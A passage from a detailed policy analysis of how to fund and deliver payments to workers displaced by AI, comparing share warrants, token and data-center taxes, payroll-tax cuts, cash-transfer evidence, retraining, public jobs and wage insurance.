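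- if the program's displacement trigger starts payments, the strike falls to 1.25 times that average;
- the warrants carry no votes, and an independent manager sells them at auction or uses them on a published schedule.

Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so warrants for 5% would cover 900 million. If the average share price were $100, the strike price would be $200. If the share price then reached $250 without mass displacement, the warrants would be worth $50 a share, or $45 billion in total, which the government could save.

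Now suppose AI displaced enough workers to start payments, but competition held Anthropic's share price to $150. The warrants would pay nothing under a fixed strike of $200, but with the strike lowered to $125, they would pay $25 a share, or $22.5 billion. The lower strike would make the warrants more valuable from the start, so companies would resist them harder and have more reason to lobby over how the government measures displacement.

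If Anthropic's share price fell to $60 in a crash, the warrants would pay nothing at either strike. The government would have to make the dividend payments from its token tax reserve, and then borrow.

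## Changing the taxes on hiring and on AI investment

Work is taxed more heavily than equipment in the US, as Bores says, but the equipment write-off he wants to reduce accounts for little of the difference. Deducting the full cost of $100,000 of AI equipment at once, instead of over several years, saves a company about $1,700. The employer's payroll tax on a $100,000 salary is $7,650. Reducing the write-off would also not apply to companies that replace staff with an AI subscription, because they own no equipment to write off.

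In his article, Bores argued that if AI substitutes for labor, the tax code is "actively subsidizing job elimination." The memo, quoted in *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement*, added that it makes fiscal sense to tax AI, "the thing that is growing," rather than wages. Payroll taxes supply 24.8% of all federal, state and local revenue, according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, so a large fall in wages would cause a shortfall in public budgets even if the tax code didn't subsidize AI.

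### A $100,000 salary and $100,000 of equipment

Suppose a profitable company can either pay someone $100,000 or buy $100,000 of computers to run AI. It can deduct either cost from its taxable profit, and at the 21% corporate tax rate, each dollar deducted saves it 21 cents in tax. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct the full price of the computers in the first year. Without that rule, it would spread the deductions over six tax years, starting with 20% in the first and 32% in the second. The table assumes a 5% interest rate and rounds to the nearest $100.

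| | Salary | Equipment, with bonus depreciation | Equipment, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,700 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax saved through deductions | $22,600 | $21,000 | $19,300 |
| Final cost to the company | $85,000 | $79,000 | $80,700 |

The worker costs about $6,000 more than the equipment, entirely because of the payroll tax. Ending bonus depreciation would close less than a third of that gap. It would close more at higher interest rates, because waiting for a deduction would cost more. At an interest rate of 8%, bonus depreciation is worth about $2,600.

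The worker pays another 7.65% out of the salary, which leaves $92,350 before income tax. Most economists think workers also bear much of the employer's half in the long run, because employers offer lower wages to make up for it. To that extent, the tax lowers workers' pay instead of making them more expensive to hire, and the gap in the table overstates the incentive to choose AI over workers. The incentive is also weaker for highly paid staff, because in 2026 employers owe only the 1.45% Medicare portion on pay above $184,500.

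Borrowing can matter more than bonus depreciation. If the company buys the computers with a 7% loan and repays a fifth of it each year, it pays $21,000 in interest over five years. Deducting that interest saves about $4,400 in tax, on top of the $21,000 in tax it saved by deducting the computers before it had paid for them. A company can borrow to pay wages too, but lenders prefer to finance things they can repossess, such as computers.

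### Estimates from before the 2025 tax law

The best-known estimates of the bias come from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's 2020 paper, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, which counted taxes on workers and investors as well as on companies. They defined the tax on labor as the gap between what an employer pays for someone's work and what the worker gets from it. They estimated this tax at 25.5%, or 33.5% including the public benefits people lose by taking a job. The equivalent tax on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, about half of it because of more generous depreciation. They estimated that it was about 5% after the 2017 tax law, which introduced full bonus depreciation.

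That break began to phase out in 2023 and would have ended in 2027. In 2025 Congress restored it permanently, at a cost of about $363 billion over ten years, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. The tax rules for equipment are therefore roughly the same as those behind the 5% estimate. But the 2025 law also let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. Much of that money pays researchers and programmers, so this change removed a tax penalty on hiring people.

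Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4%, though the gain in welfare would be worth only 0.38% of consumption. The result depends on how much less people would invest if capital taxes rose. The economists set that response at 0.65, meaning a 1% cut in what investors keep would reduce capital by 0.65%. Eric Zwick, in a comment published with the paper, pointed to estimates between 6 and 14. Robert Hall thought the best tax on capital could be about 10%, roughly what the US charged on equipment before the 2017 tax law.

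Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, objects that the low figure for equipment is mostly due to timing, since a company that deducts a machine early pays more tax later. Zwick had made a similar point. Both still accept that a difference remains, and Michel considers the employer's payroll tax the only significant difference left. The claim that the US taxes work more than equipment is much better supported than any particular estimate of the best rates.

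It is less clear that the write-off has eliminated jobs. Zwick cited research finding that employment rose about 2% more in the counties whose industries benefited most from bonus depreciation, while wages did not change. Another study he cited found that companies using the break hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. This research does not suggest that the write-off has reduced employment overall, but it is weak evidence about AI because it covers machines bought before generative AI, and a data center employs few people once it is running.

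### Who would decide that AI led to less work

Bores would reduce depreciation only "when it leads to less work." The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would presumably have to apply that test to each company. The payroll returns the IRS already has show how many people a company employs and what it pays them, and the depreciation forms show what equipment the company bought, but neither shows why a job disappeared.

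Suppose a company with 1,000 employees buys $10 million of AI servers and has 950 employees a year later. It sold a division with 20 people, left 15 positions empty when people retired, and laid off 15 people whose work the AI now does. The company could argue that AI cost 15 jobs, while the IRS might also count the empty positions and say 30. Bores did not say whether a company that failed the test would lose only bonus depreciation or all depreciation on the servers. Losing bonus depreciation would cost this company about $170,000. Losing all depreciation would cost it $2.1 million, or $140,000 for each person laid off because of AI.

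In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, an analysis for the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) list easy and hard cases. A call center that replaces its representatives with chatbots is an easy case, and a law firm that hires fewer new associates without laying anyone off is a hard one. So far, companies seem to have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring less, as the law firm does. The analysts also ask about a new company that uses AI from the start. It would have no earlier payroll for comparison, so it would keep the full deduction while competing against an older company that had lost it.

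A rule based on headcount would avoid arguments about causes, but it would penalize a company for selling a division or losing a customer. Lawrence Katz considered linking capital taxes to a company's employment in another comment on the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, but he worried that too many other things affect employment for the link to work well. Companies would also find ways around the rule, such as moving their servers into a subsidiary with no staff. Zwick noted that bonus depreciation had already created an industry of consultants who relabel parts of buildings as equipment so that clients can deduct them sooner.

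Even a perfect test would miss the most common case, in which a company buys AI as a service. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks with a $4 million AI subscription deducts the $4 million as an ordinary expense, just as it deducted the clerks' wages, and has nothing to depreciate. The equipment belongs to a cloud company, which may be hiring. To apply Bores's test, the IRS would have to trace the insurer's layoffs to particular servers that thousands of other customers also use.

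So in practice the rule would tax data-center owners, no matter who was losing jobs. If the owners passed on the full cost of losing bonus depreciation, they would have to earn about 2.2% more from their equipment. Where equipment makes up half the cost of an AI service, the service's price would then rise by about 1%, which would almost never be enough to save a clerk's job.

### Ending the write-off for data centers

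Two Democratic senators have proposed taxing data centers directly, without a test for job losses. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in July. It would end bonus depreciation for new property in any data center with at least one graphics processor and at least 20% of its use devoted to AI. Data centers with a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a private certification for green buildings, would keep the full write-off, even if they put thousands of people elsewhere out of work. The larger ones would also have to report their electricity and water use.

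Lautz and his coauthors, who work at the center-right Tax Foundation, point out that the bill does not explain how to measure the 20%. A data center might devote 15% of its floor space to AI but 40% of its electricity. They estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slightly slower growth. Most of it would come early:

| Year | Revenue, before effects on growth |
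|---|---|
| 2027 | $6.9 billion |
| 2028 | $6.4 billion |
| 2029 | $6.3 billion |
| 2030 | $6.4 billion |
| 2031 to 2033 | $6.2 billion in total |
| 2034 to 2036 | a loss of $2.2 billion in total |

The revenue fades because companies still get their deductions, only later. A company that bought $100 of servers would deduct $20 in the first year instead of $100. It would owe $16.80 more in tax that year, then recover all of it over the next five years. The government keeps gaining revenue only while companies buy more equipment each year than the year before.

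The estimate may be low. It assumes the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' data-center spending at roughly $700 billion in 2026. Some of that pays for buildings or for sites abroad, which the bill would not affect. But if the bill applied to $200 billion of equipment, the same proportions would give an estimate of about $21 billion for the first year.

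The staff wrote that white paper for Ron Wyden of Oregon, the committee's senior Democrat. The proposal would end bonus depreciation for new data centers, along with two other tax breaks, and add a tax on data centers' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate." Equipment from before 2024 would mostly be exempt. If a fifth of a data center's assets dated from 2023, its tax would fall by a fifth, unless the owner was one of the largest companies. Wyden wants to prioritize people harmed by AI when spending the money, which makes his proposal the closest in Congress to this part of Bores's plan.

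A company that runs AI in its own data center pays itself nothing, so it has no receipts to tax. For the largest companies, the staff would estimate minimum receipts from the data center's costs plus a profit margin. They would tax data centers in space but have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers.

Lautz and colleagues warn that a low tax rate on receipts can be a high rate on profit. A 4% tax takes 40% of the profit from a company that earns $10 on every $100 of sales. If the company earns $30, the tax takes about 13%. The tax would also fall on ordinary cloud storage and miss AI that runs abroad. A token tax based on the customer's location avoids both problems, so adding Wyden's tax to it would achieve little.

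The Cato Institute (2026) argues that taxes on AI equipment hurt workers, because companies invest less and wages then grow more slowly. This harm could be serious if the tax were large. But Lautz and colleagues expect Warner's bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, so the effect on wages would be tiny too.

### What neutral treatment means

ITEP and the Tax Foundation both want the tax code to treat people and machines neutrally, but they disagree about bonus depreciation. ITEP's Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. The company deducts the machine's full cost in the first year but deducts the wages over ten, which they call a bias toward machines. They would make companies deduct equipment gradually, as it wears out. The Tax Foundation's analysts would let companies deduct everything when they buy it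 and then tax the profits.

A smaller example shows how they differ. A company buys a $100 machine that lasts a year and brings in $105, a return that only matches the 5% interest rate.

- If the company deducts the machine immediately, it saves $21 in tax and so puts in $79 of its own money. A year later it pays 21% of $105 and keeps $82.95, which is still a 5% return on $79.
- If it deducts the machine at the end of the year, when the machine has worn out, it has a taxable profit of $5 and pays $1.05. Its return falls to 3.95%.

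Under immediate deduction, the tax falls only on profits above an ordinary return. If the machine brought in $200, the government would collect $42, after giving up $21 at the start. The Tax Foundation's analysts therefore expect existing taxes to capture much of any AI windfall.

The Tax Foundation has the better argument about the choice between hiring and buying machines when a company pays cash. A company that buys a $500,000 machine today spends and deducts the money today, while an employer that pays wages over ten years deducts them as it pays them. ITEP's example holds if the company borrows, because it then deducts the machine years before paying for it and also deducts the interest. ITEP's broader complaint, which the cash example does not answer, is that the tax system takes a share of a worker's ordinary pay but little of an investor's ordinary return. Whether that difference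 is fair depends on whether one thinks a government should tax income or only what people spend.

Analysts at ITEP would also sharply limit deductions for interest. They note that many supporters of immediate write-offs agree that combining them with interest deductions can create a tax shelter. That combination would be a better target for Bores than depreciation. Congress could let a company deduct AI equipment at once or deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, but not both. On $100 billion of such loans at 6%, denying the interest deduction would raise up to $1.3 billion a year. Companies would not get this money back later, whereas they would get back what they paid under Warner's bill. The hard part would be deciding which loan paid for which equipment, since a large company borrows for many purposes at once.

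### Making hiring cheaper

Bores also wants to make it "cheaper to hire people than to replace them." Cutting the employer's payroll tax would do that directly, but it would cost far more than Congress might raise from data centers. Americans earn roughly $11 trillion a year in pay that is subject to Social Security tax, so each percentage point cut would cost about $110 billion a year. Warner's bill, in its best year, would raise enough to pay for a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, or $63 on a $100,000 salary.

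Congress would also have to replace the lost revenue, because Social Security's retirement fund already faces a shortfall in the early 2030s. When Congress temporarily cut the workers' half of the tax by two percentage points in 2011 and 2012, during a weak economy, the Treasury made up the loss from general revenue, which meant borrowing. A permanent cut would need a lasting source of money and would compete with the dividend for it.

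A cut for selected workers is much more realistic. In 2010 Congress waived the employer's Social Security tax for the rest of the year on people hired after at least 60 days of little or no work. It could waive the tax again for a new hire's first year, and limit the waiver to people in their early twenties, among whom the signs of displacement are clearest. At a starting salary of $50,000, the employer would save $3,100, and a million such hires would cost $3.1 billion. Many of those people would have found jobs anyway. If the waiver led to only one in five of the hires, each extra job would cost $15,500, not much more than the $12,000 a year that a dividend of $1,000 a month would cost per person.

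Katz similarly concluded in his comment that subsidizing the wages of workers at risk from automation would be more practical than trying to tax automation. A wage subsidy also works when an employer buys AI by subscription, because it lowers the cost of employing the worker.

### Taxing investors' gains

Gordon and Patel, like ITEP, would rather tax income from capital more heavily in general. Much of AI's new wealth is in rising share prices, and investors owe no tax on a gain until they sell. If a founder's shares go from $1 billion to $2 billion, the founder owes nothing on that gain that year. If the founder dies still holding them, the heirs never pay income tax on that gain. When investors do sell shares they have held for more than a year, the top federal rate is 23.8%, compared with 37% on wages.

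ITEP's analysts describe several tax changes, including Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act, which would tax the richest investors every year on gains in publicly traded shares. These taxes wouldn't require anyone to define AI or trace layoffs to it. But they would have limited reach, because pension funds, retirement accounts and other untaxed holders own so much stock. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that households and nonprofits directly held 37% of stock in 2018. ITEP's analysts also expect legal and technical problems with taxing gains on unsold shares, and they want a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

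Higher taxes on gains would help fund a dividend but would do little for Bores's other aim. Acemoglu and colleagues note that taxing the wealth of rich people does not necessarily raise the tax on using a machine. A company choosing between hiring a clerk and subscribing to an AI service would face the same prices as before.

### What economists say about taxing robots

Economic models offer some support for taxing automation, but usually at low rates or for a limited time. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a tax of about 10% would be best if Congress left all other taxes alone. It would apply only to tasks that people still do relatively well, where a machine saves the company little money but replaces a worker, and not to tasks that machines do far better. Katz doubted that tax officials could tell the two kinds of task apart.

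Other models focus on inequality. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found the best tax on robots to be between 1% and 3.7% of their value. Their paper, *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that robots should be taxed only while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupations, are still working. Once they retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose their careers knowing what machines do. That reasoning is weaker if AI changes faster than people can train for a career.

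*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to tax automation that doesn't depend on inequality. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and most of that loss falls on other companies. If a layoff reduces the total sales of ten similar companies by $20, the company that made it loses only $2, so it automates too much. The remedy is a tax equal to the other $18. To collect it, the government would have to observe how much each company automates, which is the same problem that Bores's test has. Records of AI purchases could help, but they would not show whom the company would otherwise have hired.

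In several models, the best tax policy depends on how far the technology has advanced. Uwe Thuemmel's work, as summarized in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), favors subsidizing robots while they are new and taxing them as they get cheaper and inequality widens. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) favors starting to tax AI when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) finds any fixed policy too fragile, because nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive.

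These results favor the conditional part of Bores's idea, though they suggest applying the condition to the whole economy. South Korea has already adjusted a write-off without judging individual companies, by reducing a tax credit for investment in automation. This change is often called the first robot tax. Research cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that the reduction could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

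### Using the national trigger instead

Congress could keep bonus depreciation for AI equipment until the program's displacement trigger started payments, then suspend it for every data center. The IRS would not have to determine why any company laid off workers. The suspension would raise money early, which is a weakness in a permanent tax but would help here while slower sources of revenue grew. If it raised about $6.5 billion a year for its first four years, as Warner's bill would, it could fund payments of $1,000 a month to about 540,000 people. The same trigger could start the payroll tax waiver for young hires, though the waiver would use some of that money.

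Companies would try to buy equipment before the suspension began. Temporary tax breaks have shifted the timing of a lot of investment before, and a trigger that needs six monthly reports would give companies plenty of warning. To prevent this, once the sixth report confirmed the trigger, the law could retroactively deny the write-off for anything installed after the first report. Companies would then be somewhat unsure for half a year about a benefit worth about 2% of the price of their equipment. The suspension would also have to last for a fixed period, perhaps four years, because companies that expected it to end soon would delay their purchases and the revenue would disappear.

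## Setting the payment and paying for it

Bores's three sources of money could support people who had lost work but could not fund a meaningful payment to everyone. The budget depends far more on who receives the payment than on the tax rate. Paying $1,000 a year to roughly 270 million US adults would cost $270 billion. To raise that much, a 3% token tax would need $9 trillion of taxable AI sales, more than a quarter of the US economy. Paying $1,000 a month to three million displaced workers would cost $36 billion a year.

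### Who would be paid

Bores's wording suggests a payment to nearly everyone, but one news report limited it to people whose jobs AI had replaced. Daily Dispatch's *An 'AI dividend' stimmy* described payments to people whose jobs AI had "impacted," a looser condition that could include a translator who still has clients but earns half as much as before.

The table compares three rules at a payment of $12,000 a year.

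| | Every adult | Only people AI displaced | Less as income rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $3.24 trillion | $36 billion for three million people | More than $1 trillion if only the person's own earnings count |
| Proof needed | Identity, age and residence | That AI caused the loss of work | Income, usually from last year's tax return |
| People it would miss | Those the government has no address or bank details for | Graduates never hired, and freelancers who lost clients | People laid off since their last return, and those with a well-paid spouse |

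The third rule would cost much more than most people would guess, because about 41% of adults have no job, and most of them are retired, studying, caring for family or unable to work. Paying $12,000 to each of those 110 million people would cost $1.3 trillion a year. Counting pensions and a spouse's pay as income would reduce the cost a lot, but it would also exclude a laid-off accountant whose husband earns a good salary.

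Income records are also out of date when someone loses a job. For the first pandemic payment in 2020, the IRS used income from 2018 or 2019. People whose income had since fallen sharply had to wait months to claim the money on their next return, even if they needed it for rent.

Limiting payments to people displaced by AI keeps costs down, but it requires the government to decide why each person lost work. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to be displaced. The US tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave income and training to workers who lost jobs to imports or offshoring. Workers had to petition the Labor Department, and an investigator examined their employer's sales and production. Congress let the program's authorization lapse in 2022,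 and the department stopped certifying new groups of workers.

Job losses from AI would be harder to investigate than job losses from imports. Customs records show what entered the country, but no comparable records show which tasks a company gave to software. And if a graduate was never hired, there would be no employer to investigate.

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, contains both approaches. Its Transition Wages program would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A separate "jobseeker's allowance" would help people outside regular unemployment insurance, including gig workers. The allowance is the better model for the AI Dividend because it would depend on a person's need for work rather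 than on what a former employer had bought.

Congress could rely on the program's national trigger instead of determining why each person lost their job. Once the trigger showed that AI was displacing workers, anyone who had been out of work for long enough would qualify. Some recipients would have lost their jobs for other reasons, such as a factory fire or a canceled contract, but paying them would be a much smaller problem than running millions of investigations.

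### How far the three sources would stretch

The table combines the funding sources under two illustrative scenarios. In the first, AI sales are modest and the warrants have not paid out. In the second, AI sales reach $1 trillion a year and OpenAI and Anthropic both triple in value, so the warrants yield about $160 billion, which the government spends over ten years. Both scenarios assume that Congress has suspended the write-off for data-center equipment.

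| Money per year | $100 billion in taxable AI sales | $1 trillion in taxable AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax at 3% | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Warrants | $0 | $16 billion |
| Suspended write-off, for four years | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Total | $9.5 billion | $52.5 billion |
| Payment if every adult gets a share | $35 | $194 |
| People who could get $12,000 instead | 790,000 | 4.4 million |

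A payment of $100 a year to every adult would cost $27 billion, and the revenue raised under the stronger conditions would cover that almost twice over. It would cover about a fifth of a $1,000 payment and less than 2% of a $12,000 payment. These revenue totals are somewhat high because they ignore revenue lost from other taxes and any cut in the tax on hiring.

Sanders's proposed fund would need roughly $7 trillion in assets to pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, according to McNeal (2026) in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*.

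Even $1,000 a month would replace only a small part of most lost salaries. The median full-time worker earned about $1,200 a week in 2025, or $62,400 a year. An annual dividend of $12,000 would be 19% of that, $1,000 would be less than 2%, and $100 would be about three hours' pay. The $12,000 payment could cover rent in a cheap town, or groceries and utilities in an expensive one.

### When the money would arrive

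Households need money every month, while warrants might pay nothing for nine years and then $160 billion at once. If the government divided that sum among all adults immediately, each would get about $590, and nothing would be left for people who lost work the next year.

Alaska has dealt with a similar problem since 1982. The state saves part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays almost every resident a yearly dividend, traditionally calculated from the fund's earnings over five years. Averaging keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the payment. If Congress invested a $160 billion windfall and spent 5% of its value each year, that would be about $8 billion, enough to pay about 670,000 people $12,000 each.

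Alaska also waited six years after creating its fund in 1976 to pay the first dividend. Leddy cites Tad DeHaven's point that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, which isn't true of AI companies' shares. Averaging did not prevent political disputes over the dividend. In 2016, with oil prices low, Alaska's governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and Alaskans have argued over its size nearly every year since.

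A reserve built up before the triggers were met would help but could cover only the early months. On $100 billion of sales a year, the token tax would take more than 13 years to raise enough to pay 3.3 million people for one year. A 10% tax would take about four years if sales held up, but the rate would be much higher while few people had lost jobs to AI.

A federal reserve fund is also less secure than it sounds, because government trust funds lend their balances to the Treasury, which spends the money and owes it back. If the AI Dividend drew on its reserve during a crisis, the Treasury would probably borrow from investors to repay it. The reserve would still leave the country with less debt before the crisis, and it would give the program legal authority to pay people without waiting for Congress.

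The program would therefore need permission to borrow. Unemployment insurance already works this way. After the 2008 crisis, more than 30 states ran out of money for benefits, borrowed over $40 billion in total from the federal government, and later repaid it. The token tax could continue after the payments stopped until it had repaid the program's debt.

### What happens when people get cash

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran the trial closest to a $1,000 monthly dividend. From November 2020 to October 2023, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000 before the trial.

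In results published in 2024, people who got $1,000 were about 2 percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 hours less per week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. The estimated effects on income and employment were somewhat larger in a later version of the paper. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and on helping other people.

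Bores hopes people would use the money to learn new skills, but the trial's researchers found no clear overall increase in education or training. Younger participants may have studied more. Recipients didn't get better jobs, and they spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

The drop in work was small for a payment that raised many participants' incomes by about 40%. It also matters less for the AI Dividend, because if jobs were scarce, one person working less might leave an opening for someone else. But the trial can't show how people react to a payment that begins after they lose a career, because its participants mostly had low-paid jobs and knew the money would end after three years.

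Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to nearly everyone, so it shows effects that a trial could miss. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states before and after 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, while the share of people working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that recipients spend the money locally, which creates jobs and offsets any reduction in how much people want to work. But the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so these results are a weak guide to the effects of paying $12,000.

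The pandemic payments show that the government can pay most adults quickly if it has their bank details and doesn't need to check much about them. Congress approved $1,200 per adult on March 27, 2020, then $600 that December and $1,400 in March 2021. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after the first law passed. In 2021 the IRS sent about 90 million payments within a week of the president signing the third law.

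The 2020 stimulus payments often missed the people who most needed the money. In September 2020 the IRS wrote to about 9 million people who might have qualified but did not usually file tax returns. It had also sent almost 1.1 million payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to people who had died. Many other recipients had lost no income. In one large survey, people said they spent about 40% of the first payment and used the rest for savings or debt. This was a poor result for an insurance program, even though saving and paying down debt are sensible choices for a household.

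Unemployment insurance went to people who had lost work, but states delivered it far less smoothly. Old computer systems left many people waiting weeks for their money, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. A dividend for people out of work would have both problems unless the Labor Department prepared before payments were triggered. It could check claims against payroll records, collect bank details from people receiving unemployment benefits, and set up a simple way for recent graduates to register.

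### What retraining achieves

Congress favors training over cash payments. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that many recent AI job bills would create training programs. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) would set up a national board to support training and education as employers adopt AI.

The evidence that ordinary retraining raises earnings is weak. In a federal study of the main job-training programs, researchers randomly assigned job seekers at 28 local agencies to different levels of help. One-on-one help from staff with the job search raised earnings, but offering money for training as well did not raise them further over the next two and a half years. Mathematica, a research company, compared participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance with similar unemployed workers and found that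 the participants still earned less four years later.

The economist Benjamin Hyman studied the same program with a different method and found a better result. He compared similar workers whose petitions happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the ten years, which suggests that new skills lose value too. That could happen faster if AI keeps becoming able to do the jobs people have just trained for.

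The training programs with the best results prepare people for jobs with particular local employers. These programs screen applicants first and help with problems such as childcare and transport. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of several such programs and found earnings gains from just over 10% to more than 30%. But the programs are small and accept only some applicants. GovAI doubts that training efforts could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came sooner or were more severe than expected.

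The plan should spend a modest sum on these programs before the trigger is met, to find out which can grow. About $500 million a year would train 50,000 people at $10,000 each.

### Paying for oversight

Oversight is cheap by comparison. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into a new government team for testing advanced AI. Spending the same amount in dollars every year would take less than 7% of what a 3% tax on OpenAI's revenue would raise.

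Charging an industry for its regulation is common. Fees from the makers of drugs, medical devices, tobacco and other products provide nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget, and nuclear plants pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. But a regulator funded this way may come to depend on the industry's growth. Congress could avoid this by giving the AI regulator a fixed amount each year instead of a percentage of the tax. That money should be kept separate from the dividend, since a wave of layoffs would put pressure on Congress to spend all the tax revenue on checks just as companies were deploying AI faster.

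### Jobs instead of checks

Greg Casar would use the AI tax to fund jobs. The Work Protection Administration in his bill would give competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits to hire people for work such as childcare, elder care and building homes. PRIA lists 17 eligible areas, including local news. The jobs would be at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage comparable to federal employees' and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person, rather than a machine, would have to do the main duties.

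Casar objects that a small basic income would leave people with a little money and no role. Americans "want to contribute," he told the Times in the interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog. He is nearly as doubtful about relying on training alone, which he compared to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic."

His model is the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, which employed about 8.5 million people over eight years and more than three million at its peak. Casar concedes that it had flaws but says it shows how quickly government can create jobs when it decides to. The Civil Works Administration was even faster, hiring about four million people in roughly two months in the winter of 1933–34, but it put them directly on a federal payroll. Competitive grants would take longer because each city or charity would have to apply, wait for approval and then recruit.

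Public jobs also cost more per person than a dividend. At $20 an hour for 35 hours a week, a year's wages come to $36,400. Payroll tax, health coverage, supervision and materials could bring the total to $50,000. A million such jobs would cost $50 billion, enough to pay a $12,000 dividend to more than four million people. Casar's tax, at its starting rate of 3%, would raise enough from a company with OpenAI's revenue to fund about 30,000 jobs.

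The public gets useful work in return for the extra money. If a childcare worker provides care worth $35,000 to parents, the net cost of a $50,000 job is $15,000, close to the cost of a dividend. The value of the work depends on how well local agencies choose and manage it. A review of more than 200 evaluations by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found that public jobs did little to help people find regular employment later, and sometimes hurt their chances. This is an argument against using the program as a bridge to private work, but a much weaker one against using it if AI has permanently reduced the number of private jobs.

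Bores had already replied in the memo, where he said the dividend was about "expanding freedom and choice." A 58-year-old bookkeeper might want to look after a sick parent, finish a degree or start a business, and a grant program in another town would not help with any of those. Cash also helps people who cannot work 30 hours a week. This is a good answer if the payment is $1,000 a month. It does not answer Casar's objection to a small payment to everyone, because $194 a year gives a person without wages little choice.

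The two programs could work together. Cash would arrive first, and grants would then create public jobs for people who wanted them. But at the rates both men have in mind, the token tax could not pay for both programs on a large scale.

### Higher unemployment benefits

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would replace at least 75% of an unemployed worker's wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call. It would also fund small businesses and grants for "paid service-to-career pathways" into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence.

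If the law set no cap, 75% of the median full-time worker's pay would be $900 a week, or $23,400 over 26 weeks. A dividend of $1,000 a month would take almost two years to pay that much. States already paid an average of just under $500 a week in 2025, so the increase would cost at least $10 billion for every million workers who used all 26 weeks. Kelly's office did not respond when Roll Call asked how much the bill's taxes would raise.

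Kelly's benefit suits someone who needs a few months to find similar work. It is much less useful if the whole occupation has shrunk. Higher unemployment benefits also do nothing for graduates who have never held a job, though the service grants could reach them. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argued in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) that national service jobs could give experience and judgment to entry-level workers squeezed out by AI. Sperling had also helped to announce Casar's bill, so at least one prominent supporter sees no need to choose between the two bills.

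According to Blake, Wyden would instead extend the benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. That threshold is more than double the rate in late 2026. If AI displaced three million people, unemployment would still be far below it.

### Insuring wages

Many displaced workers find another job but earn less. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 and over could get wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. The new job had to pay less than $50,000 a year. A worker whose annual pay fell from $62,400 to $42,400 would have reached the limit after one year.

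Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points over the following two years. The older workers also earned more over the longer term, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The program paid for itself by raising tax revenue and reducing spending on unemployment benefits.

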